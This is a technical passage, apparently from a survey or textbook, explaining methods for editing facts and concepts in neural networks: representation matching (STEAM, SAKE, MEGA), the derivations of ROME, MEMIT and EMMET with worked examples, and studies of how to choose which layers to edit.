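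The edit also cannot select which properties carry over. Treating snow as road removes useful evidence if recognising a class depends on snow. Santurkar and colleagues looked for this harm in the 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 92.3% to 91.1%, a net loss of three correctly classified images, but they warn that the edit may be unsuitable when some classes cannot be recognised without snow.

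The problem is worse for facts about people. Suppose an edit matches the state for Danielle Darrieux to the state for Agatha Christie because Christie spoke English. Later layers can use the same state to answer questions about occupation, birthplace and nationality, so the edit may also change Darrieux's occupation to novelist and her birthplace to Torquay. Cross-entropy has the opposite weakness, since it specifies only the answer "English".

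### Targets for facts in language models

A factual edit request specifies an answer but no obvious target input. *STEAM* (Jeong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) builds a target from other facts that have the same answer. To move the Eiffel Tower to London, for example, it collects statements from the Wikidata database whose answer is London, such as the statement that the River Thames flows through London. It keeps the statements that the model completes correctly, samples up to 64 with a balance of relations, and averages the hidden states at the position where the model predicts "London". Averaging should cancel much of what is particular to each statement and retain what the statements share. The choice of examples therefore gives some control over which properties the edit transfers.

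STEAM then adds a matching term to rank-one editing. During the search for the value to write into the MLP matrix, this term rewards hidden states in layers 13 to 17 that point in the same direction as the average. The usual loss on the new answer remains, so STEAM combines the two kinds of objective. For single edits across three models, the score on questions that combine the edited fact with another fact rose by 2.0 to 5.7 points. On GPT-J, it rose from 32.4 to 37.0, with almost no change in reliability, generality or locality. The method needs an answer that the model already knows well, so the researchers dropped 215 of 1,031 edits for GPT-J because they could not find 32 usable facts.

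The new fact can also supply its own target if it appears in the prompt. Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *SAKE*, use this to edit a model while it runs, without changing its weights. For the Darrieux request, their method would work as follows:

1. A language model writes about 100 paraphrases of the prompt and, if wanted, prompts about consequences of the new fact.
2. The model being edited processes each prompt, and the method records the final token's hidden state after the last layer. These are the source states.
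3. The model processes each prompt again after an instruction not to mention French and to repeat a sentence with the answer English. These are the target states.
4. The method computes a map from the source states to the target states.
5. When a later query falls within the edit scope, the map replaces the final token's hidden state before the model predicts the next token.

The map is linear, $m(h) = Ah + b$, with

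$$A = \Sigma_s^{-1/2}\bigl(\Sigma_s^{1/2}\,\Sigma_t\,\Sigma_s^{1/2}\bigr)^{1/2}\Sigma_s^{-1/2}, \qquad b = \mu_t - A\mu_s,$$

where $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$ are the means of the source and target states and $\Sigma_s$ and $\Sigma_t$ are their covariances. With a single dimension, this reduces to $m(h) = \mu_t + \frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_s}(h - \mu_s)$: subtract the old mean, rescale the spread, and add the new mean. For normal distributions, it is the map that moves one distribution onto the other with the least total movement, a problem known as optimal transport.

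The map matches two sets of states as a whole, not each prompt with its own counterpart. The one-line guarantee therefore does not apply to any particular query, even though the map acts at the one place where a single hidden state determines the prediction. On CounterFact with GPT-2 XL, adding only the difference between the two means gave 35.5% generality, while the full map, which also matches the spread, gave 84.9%.

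Locality depends almost entirely on a separate test of whether a query falls within the edit's scope. SAKE applies the map only if the query's embedding, a vector that summarises its text, lies within a set distance of the centre of the edit's own prompts. For queries beyond that distance, the model behaves exactly as before. Increasing the distance improves generality and lowers locality. Deleting the map undoes the edit. Scialanga and colleagues note that their method does not handle reversed facts, such as a question that gives the new answer and asks for the subject.

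### Steering several layers

SAKE acts after the last layer. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, asked whether earlier layers would be better to edit. They compared models before and after successful edits, splitting the log-probability of each answer into contributions from every attention and MLP component. For all four methods they tested, including rank-one editing and MEMIT, which change only MLP weights, attention in the middle and late layers contributed most of the increase in the new answer's log-probability. This fits the limit on matching a single token, since an edit at the subject's name affects the answer only after later attention has passed the information on.

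Their own method, MEGA, keeps SAKE's scope test and its idea of a map between two sets of states, but applies maps across a range of layers, where attention output joins the running sum. It first compresses the states to 512 dimensions. They compared the methods on 120 CounterFact edits (the last column gives how often a model kept the new answer after a prompt suggested that the old one was right):

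| Model and method | Reliability | Generality | Locality | Under doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL, rank-one editing | 100 | 80 | 86 | 7 |
| GPT-2 XL, SAKE | 99 | 85 | 83 | 99 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEGA | 99 | 93 | 87 | 100 |
| Llama 2 7B, rank-one editing | 100 | 81 | 91 | 41 |
| Llama 2 7B, SAKE | 98 | 83 | 84 | 96 |
| Llama 2 7B, MEGA | 99 | 91 | 89 | 97 |

These edits probably resist doubt because the methods act on late hidden states, where a map can override whatever the model has already taken from the prompt, including the suggestion that the edit is wrong. This could be a drawback when a user has a good reason to supply a different answer.

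The results were weaker on Popular, a dataset about well-known people and places that tests the consequences of an edit. SAKE gave the new answer to fewer than half of the edit prompts and MEGA to about 80%, while rank-one editing succeeded on at least 96%. Scialanga and colleagues had found SAKE better than rank-one editing at one type of two-step question on Llama 2, with 44% against 28%. Cao and colleagues found the reverse, with 13% for SAKE and 20% for rank-one editing. They used a smaller selection of edits and a different model to write the paraphrases, and either could explain some of the gap between the two studies.

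The analysis of attention also narrows the choice of layers but does not fully determine it. For GPT-2 XL, the best range was layers 15 to 40 on CounterFact and 31 to 47 on Popular.

### The same objective for activations and for weights

Methods that change hidden states at run time usually have different objectives from methods that change weights, which makes the two hard to compare. In *Where a New Concept Must Enter* (August 2026), Qiu, Wu and colleagues used one objective for both. Their main model, BAGEL, has 28 layers and can both describe and draw images. They created 56 new concepts, each a 3D object with an invented name, and tried to make the model draw the object when a prompt contained its name.

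The target for each name is an average hidden state, taken over eight images of the object as the model processes them at a chosen layer. An exact match would be a mistake here. States for text and images differ by a large constant offset, and copying the image state onto the name produced a change large enough to destabilise the network. Qiu and colleagues therefore subtract the group average from each side and match only the directions that remain. If $t_k$ is the state for name $k$, $v_k$ the state for its images, and a bar marks the average over the group, the edited state is

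$$t_k' = \bar t + \|t_k - \bar t\|\,\frac{v_k - \bar v}{\|v_k - \bar v\|}.$$

The edit changes only the name's direction from its group average, keeping the average and the name's distance from it the same. This formula gives the activation edit directly, with no training. For the weight edit, the researchers train low-rank adapters for 480 steps. The loss pulls each name's direction towards its own object and away from the other objects in a group of eight.

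A drawing counted as correct if an image-recognition model matched it to the right object out of 24. The unedited model succeeded 3.9% of the time. The activation edit did best at layer 7, with 58.4%, and the weight edit at layer 14, with 80.8%. At layer 14, the activation edit had no measurable effect, even though the internal states matched almost perfectly. The useful layers thus depend on the type of edit as well as on the model. The two edits probably differ because a loss measured at layer 14 also trains adapters in earlier layers. The name's states then change in those layers too, and the layers that draw the image can use them.

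The experiment also shows that matching states in the wrong place can achieve little. Qiu and colleagues applied the same loss after the last layer of a model already trained to describe the objects. Their measure of alignment, which is 1 when every name lies closest to its own object, rose from 0.58 to 1.00, but drawing accuracy fell from 56% to 49%. Improving the match there could not help because no later attention layer could carry the name's state to the rest of the computation.

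Each name had to be paired with its own object's direction. When the researchers instead gave each name another object's direction at layer 3, with a change of the same size, none of the drawings matched the right object.

The model also learned less about a name from matching than the drawings suggest. In tests on one group of eight concepts, the model with the weight edit at layer 14 picked the correct name from four options for 89% of images. Without options in the prompt, it ranked the first token of the correct name highest only 9% of the time, below the 12.5% expected by chance. A model trained with cross-entropy to describe the objects reached 92%. The matching loss changes what the model does when given the name, but it has no term for producing the name when the model processes the object.

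However, matching internal states did little damage to the model's drawings of unrelated things. On 553 ordinary prompts, its score fell from 68.1% to 68.0% after the weight edit, but to 40.1% after standard training on images of the new objects. Both methods taught the model to draw those objects about equally well. Qiu and colleagues attribute the damage to the image-generation loss, because the methods that didn't use it preserved nearly all of the model's general ability.

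How the network represents an input also affects whether that input can supply a usable target. Qiu and colleagues repeated the activation edit on three more models. It worked on one, which, like BAGEL, processes images with an encoder that represents their meaning. It failed on the other two, which use image codes trained to reconstruct pictures. The same procedure worked on those two models when the target was the state for a real word, such as "elephant", so the failure came from the image states rather than the editing procedure.

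## Writing a new association into a weight matrix

Like representation matching, rank-one editing, or ROME, aims for a target state, but it computes the target from the new answer and writes it into a single MLP matrix. Most locate-then-edit methods still build on ROME. For the Darrieux request, it has three steps:

1. Find the key that enters the matrix at the end of "Danielle Darrieux".
2. Search for a value that would make the rest of the network answer "English" if the matrix produced it there.
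3. Change the matrix so that it maps this key to this value, with as little effect as possible on its other outputs.

In GPT-2 XL, the matrix is $W_{proj}$ in layer 18, and it contains about 10 million weights. Meng and colleagues chose this layer by tracing which hidden states most affected factual answers. Only the second step uses gradient descent, and it adjusts only the 1,600 numbers in the value. The third step has an exact formula.

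### Averaging the key

The key at the end of "Danielle Darrieux" varies with the preceding text. To get a key that works in many contexts, Meng and colleagues put short random texts $x_j$, which the model itself generates, in front of the name $s$ and average the results:

$$k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s).$$

The paper's main text describes 50 prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, while its appendix describes 20 prefixes of 5 or 10 tokens. Averaging over prefixes helps a little. Removing them lowered a combined score for reliability, generality and locality on CounterFact from 89.2 to 86.1, while using longer prefixes or more of them made almost no difference. Later methods, including *SUIT* (2025), have kept this step.

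Words after the name do not affect the key, so requests to change Darrieux's mother tongue and her occupation use the same key and differ only in their values.

### Searching for the value

To find the value, ROME runs the network on the edit prompt and replaces the MLP's output at the last token of the name with a trial vector $z$. Every later layer then computes as usual. Gradient descent adjusts $z$, and no weights change during the search. The objective is

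$$v = \arg\min_z\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log p_z(\text{English} \mid x_j + p) \;+\; \beta\,D_{KL}\bigl(p_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid p')\bigr),$$

where $p_z$ is the model's distribution with $z$ in place, $p$ is the edit prompt and $p'$ is "Danielle Darrieux is a". The search takes at most 20 steps and stops early if the loss reaches 0.05, which would correspond to a probability of about 95% for "English" if the second term were zero. Since the hidden state is a running sum, choosing the MLP's output also sets the target hidden state after that layer.

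The second term penalises changes in what the model takes the subject to be. If the unedited model continues $p'$ with "French actress", a value that changes the continuation to "university" increases the loss. Meng and colleagues call this unwanted change essence drift. The penalty does not always prevent it. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL wrote in one sample that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

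The penalty's contribution is hard to judge because the reported values of its weight $\beta$ differ. The ROME paper sets $\beta$ to 100, but Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, report a default of 0.0625 for GPT-J in ROME's published code. With either weight, the penalty covers only one prompt about the subject, so a value can satisfy it and still change the birthplace the model gives for Darrieux.

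Many different values could make "English" likely, and the loss does not favour one that resembles the model's usual state for native speakers of English. STEAM's matching term, described above, is meant to favour such a value.

### Deriving the smallest disturbance

Let $\Delta$ be the change to the matrix $W$, and let $r = v - Wk$ be the change that the edit needs in the matrix's output. The new association holds exactly if $\Delta k = r$. For any other key $k'$, the output shifts by $\Delta k'$. The average squared length of this shift over ordinary text is

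$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta k'\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}(\Delta C \Delta^{\top}), \qquad C = \mathbb{E}\bigl[k'k'^{\top}\bigr].$$

The second-moment matrix $C$ records how large each entry of an ordinary key tends to be and how the entries vary together. ROME minimises this average disturbance subject to $\Delta k = r$. With a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers, one for each entry of the output, the function to make stationary is

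$$\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{tr}(\Delta C\Delta^{\top}) - \Lambda^{\top}(\Delta k - r).$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $\Delta$ to zero gives $\Delta C = \Lambda k^{\top}$. Because $C$ is symmetric, this means $\Delta = \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}$. Putting this into the constraint gives $\Lambda\,(k^{\top}C^{-1}k) = r$, and therefore

$$\Delta = \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}.$$

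The problem is convex, so this solution gives the minimum if $C$ is invertible. The remaining disturbance is $\|r\|^2 / (k^{\top}C^{-1}k)$.

Meng and colleagues reach the same formula by assuming that training made $W$ the least-squares fit to a set of stored keys and values. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, instead penalise changes to the matrix's current outputs, as the derivation here does, so they need no assumption about how the matrix came to produce those outputs.

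ROME has $C^{-1}k$ where a fine-tuning step has $k$, so the effect on another key $k'$ no longer depends on plain overlap. Its output shifts by

$$\Delta k' = \frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}k'}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}\; r.$$

Ideally, the fraction is near 1 for rewordings of the Darrieux prompt and near 0 for Montesquieu.

### A worked example

Let $W$ be the identity matrix, and let the edit map the key $k = (1,1)$ to the value $v = (1,3)$. The current output is $(1,1)$, so $r = (0,2)$. Suppose that four ordinary keys in five contain only the first feature, that the others contain only the second, and that each has a squared length of 5. The second moments are then $4/5 \times 5 = 4$ and $1/5 \times 5 = 1$, so

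$$C = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k = \begin{pmatrix}0.25\\ 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad k^{\top}C^{-1}k = 1.25.$$

The formula gives

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{1.25}\begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0.4 & 1.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second row adds up to 2, so the edited matrix maps $(1,1)$ to $(1,3)$ as required. Ignoring $C$, by replacing it with the identity, would spread the change equally over both features. These are the squared shifts in the output for ordinary keys:

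| Second row of $\Delta$ | Common key | Rare key | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $(1, 1)$, ignoring $C$ | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| $(0.4, 1.6)$, using $C$ | 0.8 | 12.8 | 3.2 |

Using $C$ reduces the average disturbance from 5 to 3.2, but it does this by reducing the disturbance in the common direction and increasing it in the rare one. The squared shift for a rare key is more than twice what it would be without $C$. The formula minimises an average, so it can allow a large error on an unusual input if that slightly reduces the error on many common ones.

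The sample behind $C$ includes every token in a set of Wikipedia articles, not just the names of people and places, so Montesquieu's key has no special weight in it. ROME's preservation term therefore promotes locality on neighbouring subjects only indirectly.

### Estimating the second moments

Nobody knows which keys the model needs to preserve, but the formula requires only their second moments. Meng and colleagues describe a sample of 100,000 keys. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, count about 44 million keys per layer in the standard procedure for MEMIT, ROME's successor. The difference may be because the software samples 100,000 articles rather than 100,000 tokens. Collecting these keys for all the layers MEMIT edits takes about 36 hours for GPT-J on one graphics card. The resulting matrices can be reused for every edit.

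Each sampled key adds a rank-one matrix to $C$, so $C$ is invertible only if the sample includes at least as many linearly independent keys as a key has entries. This minimum is 6,400 keys for GPT-2 XL and 16,384 for GPT-J. Gupta and colleagues found that sampling only the minimum harmed the edits, but sampling twice as many keys gave nearly the same CounterFact results as the full procedure on both models. On Llama 2 7B, MEMIT needed about ten times the minimum to work reliably, which is still less than 0.4% of the usual number of keys.

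A rough estimate of $C$ thus seems enough for single edits and batches. However, Gupta and colleagues did not measure how the smaller sample affected the models' other abilities, where a better estimate might help more.

### ROME's first results

By CounterFact's lenient standard, ROME reached 100% reliability and 96.4% generality in GPT-2 XL, while locality, measured on neighbour prompts, fell only from 78.1% to 75.4%. In GPT-J, generality was 99.1% and locality 78.9%. None of the other methods Meng and colleagues tested, including fine-tuning and MEND, did well on both generality and locality.

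Fifteen volunteers also compared text from the edited models. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact than text from fine-tuning with a limit on each weight, but they found ROME's text somewhat less fluent.

### MEMIT and batches of edits

To write thousands of associations at once, MEMIT gives up ROME's exactness and minimises the total error on the new associations along with the disturbance to the old ones. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys of the requested edits and the columns of $R$ the changes they need. The objective is

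$$\min_{\Delta}\; \|\Delta K - R\|^2 + \lambda\operatorname{tr}(\Delta C\Delta^{\top}).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $(\Delta K - R)K^{\top} + \lambda\Delta C = 0$, which rearranges to

$$\Delta = RK^{\top}\bigl(KK^{\top} + \lambda C\bigr)^{-1}.$$

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, still present this objective as the common form behind many locate-then-edit methods. (AlphaEdit, which appeared in an earlier comparison, also restricts the change to directions that ordinary keys hardly use.)

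For a single edit, MEMIT's change is ROME's multiplied by the fraction

$$\frac{s}{s + \lambda}, \qquad s = k^{\top}C^{-1}k.$$

In the worked example $s$ is 1.25, which gives these results:

| $\lambda$ | Share of the wanted change | Output for $(1,1)$ | Average disturbance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ROME) | 100% | $(1, 3)$ | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 93% | $(1, 2.85)$ | 2.7 |
| 1 | 56% | $(1, 2.11)$ | 1.0 |

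At $\lambda = 1$, the edit achieves a little over half of the wanted change and causes less than a third of the disturbance. This is often a good tradeoff because the new answer may become the most likely one well before the output reaches the target.

Meng and colleagues use a $\lambda$ of 15,000 for GPT-J, which would almost eliminate the edit in the toy example. But $s$ is far larger in a real layer. Its average over ordinary keys equals the number of entries in a key, because $\mathbb{E}[k'^{\top}C^{-1}k'] = \operatorname{tr}(C^{-1}C)$. GPT-J's keys have 16,384 entries, so an edit to a key with average $s$ would make $16{,}384/(16{,}384 + 15{,}000)$, or 52%, of the wanted change. The averaged key for a person's name may be far from typical, so the real share could be very different.

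Meng and colleagues found that raising $\lambda$ improved locality and fluency but reduced reliability and generality, as the formula implies. The combined score was highest when $\lambda$ was around 10,000.

MEMIT divides the change among several layers, six in GPT-J. Meng and colleagues justify this by citing earlier work, which found that edits are more robust when the weights change less. Dividing the change also reduces the shortfall, because the method works out what is still missing before it edits each layer.

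Because MEMIT spreads an edit across several layers, it searches for a target hidden state after the last of them rather than a target output for one MLP. It adds a vector $\delta$ to the subject's hidden state and adjusts $\delta$ by gradient descent to make the new answer likely when random prefixes precede the prompt. In GPT-J, it keeps the norm of $\delta$ below three-quarters of the original hidden state's norm.

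After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% on reliability, 88.6% on generality and 73.7% on locality. ROME, applied to the same facts one after another, scored about 50% on all three. Meng and colleagues also used MEMIT to add the results of the November 2022 United States elections to GPT-J, with 100% reliability and 94% generality.

### EMMET and exact batches

Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli asked whether a batch could satisfy ROME's strict condition. Their method, EMMET, minimises the same disturbance but requires $\Delta K = R$, so that every new association holds exactly. The derivation is the same as for ROME, with one vector of multipliers for each edit, and leads to

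$$\Delta = R\,\bigl(K^{\top}C^{-1}K\bigr)^{-1}K^{\top}C^{-1}.$$

If the batch contains only one edit, $K^{\top}C^{-1}K$ is the number in the denominator of ROME's formula, and the two methods coincide. MEMIT's formula looks different, but a standard matrix identity turns it into nearly the same expression:

| Method | New associations | Weight change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ROME | One, exact | $r\,(k^{\top}C^{-1}k)^{-1}k^{\top}C^{-1}$ |
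| EMMET | Many, exact | $R\,(K^{\top}C^{-1}K)^{-1}K^{\top}C^{-1}$ |
| MEMIT | Many, approximate | $R\,(K^{\top}C^{-1}K + \lambda I)^{-1}K^{\top}C^{-1}$ |

EMMET is therefore what MEMIT becomes as $\lambda$ approaches zero, provided that the keys in the batch are independent.

Fitting every association exactly can greatly disturb other outputs when two keys are almost the same. In the worked example, suppose the batch also includes the key $(1, 0.9)$, whose output is already correct and should not change. To shift the output by 2 for the original key and by 0 for this one, the second row of $\Delta$ has to be $(-18, 20)$, which raises the average disturbance from 3.2 to 1,696. MEMIT with $\lambda = 0.1$ instead shifts the outputs by 1.05 and 0.94, so each shift misses its target by about 1, but the average disturbance is only 1.1.

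Gupta and colleagues ran into this problem in practice, because $K^{\top}C^{-1}K$ was often nearly singular. To stabilise the method, they added 0.1 to each diagonal entry of this matrix. As the table shows, MEMIT differs from EMMET only by adding a multiple of the identity to the same matrix. The version they tested is therefore MEMIT with a smaller effective $\lambda$, and it no longer satisfies the constraints exactly.

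In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, the two methods performed almost identically at batch sizes up to 10,000 and harmed the models' other abilities to a similar degree. The researchers had hoped that exact edits would do less harm. They suggest that exactness does not help because an averaged key is itself only an approximation. That seems reasonable, but there is a simpler algebraic explanation for at least part of the similarity.

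It could also explain why EMMET needed a larger preservation weight to reach its best score. In the exact formula, multiplying $C$ by any constant has no effect, because the constant cancels. With the added 0.1, EMMET behaves like MEMIT with one-tenth of the stated weight, so it would need ten times the weight to match MEMIT.

Their comparison of single edits in a single layer tests the two objectives more cleanly. On GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, ROME and MEMIT scored within a fraction of a point of each other. On Llama 2 7B, MEMIT had lower generality than ROME (91.7% against 96.7%) and slightly higher locality (82.8% against 80.8%). A smaller step in the same direction should lower generality and raise locality in this way.

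### When the key does not match

The formula controls the output of one matrix for one key. Whether the edited model answers "English" depends first on whether the prompt produces a key close enough to the one used in the edit.

An error in ROME's original code showed how much can go wrong here. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the code used the averaged key $k$ in some places and the key from the bare prompt, $k^{o}$, in others:

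$$\Delta = \frac{(v - Wk^{o})\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k^{o}}.$$

If the two keys are similar, this makes little difference. If they are very different, the denominator can be close to zero, which makes the weight change very large, and a single edit could then leave the model repeating one word.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, identified the edits that cause this. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject of these edits was nearly always a single token at the start of the prompt. The first token can attend only to itself, and its keys are quite unlike those at later positions. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for these edits and 9.6 for normal ones. The worst edit raised the model's perplexity from 69 to about 26,000. Llama 2 is mostly unaffected because its software inserts a special token at the start of every input.

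Using the averaged key throughout prevented the collapse. It also improved ordinary edits, raising generality from 96.3% to 99.1% and locality from 75.8% to 80.6% in Gupta and colleagues' test of 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J. But for the problem cases in GPT-2 XL, Yang and colleagues found that the corrected method gave the new answer only 5% of the time, because the prompt still began with the subject and its key therefore differed from the one used in the edit. Adding random text before the prompt raised reliability to 100%, but generality reached only 17%.

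Two requests about the same subject have the opposite problem, because their keys match too closely. In the worked example, suppose one request requires the output for $(1,1)$ to change by $(0,2)$ and another requires it to change by $(2,0)$. A matrix can give only one output for each key, so EMMET's formula has no solution. MEMIT's formula, with a very small $\lambda$, changes the output by the average of the two, $(1,1)$.

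*MEMIT-Merge* (2025) tests this with two sets of edits that differ only in whether the subjects are distinct or all the same. Batch size made almost no difference when the subjects were distinct, but when they were all the same, MEMIT's success rate dropped sharply at two edits and fell below 50% at ten. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) found that the keys for two facts about the same subject in GPT-J had a cosine similarity close to 1, and that the first edit succeeded much less often when the second was about the same subject than when it was about a different one.

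### When the value or the later layers do not fit

Even if the keys match perfectly, the value may be right only for the prompt used in the search. The search for the Darrieux edit tests one wording with different text in front of it. It doesn't test "Danielle Darrieux spoke the language" or a sentence that denies the fact, although the key at the end of her name is the same in all these prompts. The later layers may use the new value differently in each case.

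After an edit, the value that a model produces for a subject still depends on the preceding text. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) found that editing with MEMIT made the values for the same subject vary more across different preceding texts than they had before the edit. The paper proposes CoRE, which uses prefixes that contain the subject and the old and new answers, and penalizes differences between the values.

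After the edit, the later layers may also receive slightly different input than they did during the search for the value. During that search, ROME replaces the MLP's output at only one token. The edited matrix processes every token in the prompt and shifts the output wherever a token's key overlaps with the edited one. These shifts are usually small, since single edits often succeed, but the search does not account for them.

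Finally, some prompts about the same fact never produce the edited key. In an example from Meng and colleagues, a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", because it has to recall the first from the tower's name and the second from the city's. Changing both therefore takes two edits.

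## Choosing the layers to edit and setting their targets

The formulas for ROME and MEMIT apply to any layer, so researchers must choose the layers by other means. If an edit covers several layers, they must also decide what each one should contribute. The loss on the new answer doesn't determine either choice, because edits can succeed at almost any depth and differ mainly in their side effects, as the layer search for fine-tuning showed.

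### What changes with depth

Earlier layers compute the keys that enter a layer, so editing that layer alone does not change them. The edited layer can produce different outputs for two inputs only if their keys already differ. In the first layer, the key at the last token of a name reflects little more than that token and what one round of attention has gathered from the tokens before it. Two people with the same surname may therefore have almost the same key in the first layer but more distinct keys several layers later.

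Suppose an edit has to shift the output for Danielle Darrieux but not for another actress, and their keys are $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, -0.1)$ at an early layer and $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ at a later one. The simplest rank-one update shifts the other actress's output by 98% as much as Darrieux's at the early layer, and not at all at the later one. An extra condition could keep her output fixed at the early layer too, but the weight change would have to be about seven times as large as at the later layer, which risks changing the outputs for other inputs. Editing several layers helps, because a change to an earlier layer can move the keys apart before they reach a later one.

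Depth also determines how much computation follows the change. After an early edit, many layers process the new hidden state. Their attention can carry it from the name to the end of the prompt, but the layers can also amplify or distort it. A late edit avoids most of that distortion but may come too late for attention to carry the change that far. After the last attention layer, nothing can pass from "Darrieux" to the end of the prompt, so changing the hidden state at her name no longer affects the answer.

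Both considerations apply to representation matching as well. A match at one layer removes whatever separates the two keys there, so it costs least at a depth where a snowy road and an ordinary road differ only in a feature for snow. An early match lets nearly the whole network treat the two inputs alike, but any gap that remains passes through more layers. A late match leaves fewer layers in which the gap can grow, but in a transformer other tokens have already gathered information from the unmatched state. (The choice of layer also affects how edited classifiers cope with unfamiliar images, which a later section covers.)

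### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues chose layers for ROME and MEMIT by causal tracing, which estimates where a network carries the information it needs for an answer. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", it has three steps:

1. Run the model normally, and record its hidden states and the probability of "Seattle".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for the tokens of "The Space Needle". The model can no longer identify the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
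3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the recorded state for one token at one layer, and let the later layers compute as usual.

The tracing effect is the rise in probability between the second run and the third:

$$p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, one state restored}) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise}).$$

For this prompt, the noise lowers the probability from 0.923 to 0.001, so a large effect means the restored state carries much of the information the noise destroyed. Because restoring a single layer usually has a small effect, researchers often restore the MLP outputs of five or ten neighbouring layers together.

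Averaged over many facts, the effect of MLP layers was largest at the last token of the subject, in the early and middle part of the network. On this basis Meng and colleagues edited layer 6 of GPT-J's 28 layers with ROME and layers 4 to 9 with MEMIT. (These numbers count from one. Many papers count from zero, which lowers each by one.)

### Tracing a fact does not show where to edit it

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best at the layer where the tracing effect for that fact is strongest. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this prediction separately for each fact. They took a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For many of these, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

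They then edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers and compared the result with the tracing effect there. Their main measure of success was the rise in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible rise:

$$\frac{p_{\theta'}(\text{new}) - p_{\theta}(\text{new})}{1 - p_{\theta}(\text{new})}.$$

At layer 6, edit success and tracing effect had a correlation of −0.13, so edits did slightly worse where the tracing effect was stronger. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. In a regression over all the layers, the edit layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%.

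The choice of layer matters less than the 94.7% suggests. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance is probably between the last layer and the others. The layer explained only 27.9% of the variance on rewordings and 1.1% on neighbouring subjects. Tracing still added little, 2.4 points on rewordings and 0.5 points on neighbouring subjects.

Hase and colleagues considered whether the mismatch came from the task, since tracing restores a true answer and editing installs a false one. They designed four other tasks that come closer to tracing:

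- Tracing reversal trains the model to give the answer that it gave when the subject was noisy.
- Fact erasure lowers the probability of the true answer.
- Fact amplification raises the probability of the true answer.
- Fact forcing keeps the noise in the input and trains the model to give the true answer anyway. This has no practical use, but it has the same input and the same goal as tracing.

The table gives the percentage of variance in success that the layer explains, without and with the tracing effect:

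| Task | ROME: layer | ROME: with tracing | Fine-tuning five layers: layer | Fine-tuning five layers: with tracing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Installing a false answer | 94.7 | 94.8 | 77.5 | 77.7 |
| Tracing reversal | 29.4 | 31.0 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| Fact erasure | 85.7 | 85.8 | 69.8 | 70.0 |
| Fact amplification | 88.0 | 88.0 | 42.4 | 43.6 |
| Fact forcing | 42.2 | 42.5 | 63.4 | 66.6 |

The gain of 3.2 points for fact forcing was the largest for any task and method. Even for fact forcing, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, for ZsRE, for a different localization method that sets states to zero, and for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

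A possible explanation is that the hidden state is a running sum, so an edit at one layer can outweigh the contributions of several others, earlier or later. Hase and colleagues propose that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Tracing would then show which layers the model uses now, while an edit needs only a layer that *could* supply the answer. Tracing still helped identify the last token of the subject as the place to edit, and ROME works better there than at other tokens.

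### One layer for all edits, or one for each

Even if tracing cannot pick the best layer for each fact, another method might. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, measured how much such a method could improve editing. For three models and five datasets, they made every edit at every layer with the corrected version of ROME. They then compared the best layer for each request with the single layer that had the best average over the dataset, which they call a golden layer. Their reliability score is the share of the new answer's tokens that the edited model predicts correctly, given the correct earlier tokens.

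On ZsRE and CounterFact, the single layer came within 2.4 points of the best layer for each request in all three models. The gap was larger on WikiBio, a dataset with much longer text. These are the results for GPT-2 XL on WikiBio, including a method that Datta and colleagues propose for estimating the golden layer from gradients:

| How the layer is chosen | Reliability |
| --- | --- |
| Best layer for each request | 89.0 |
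| Best single layer | 82.6 |
| Estimate from gradients | 74.8 |
| Causal tracing | 68.9 |

The top row is an upper limit because it shows the best of 48 edits, chosen after seeing all the scores. Some of those edits probably came out best by luck. No practical method could gain the full 6.4 points, and the gap is smaller on most datasets.

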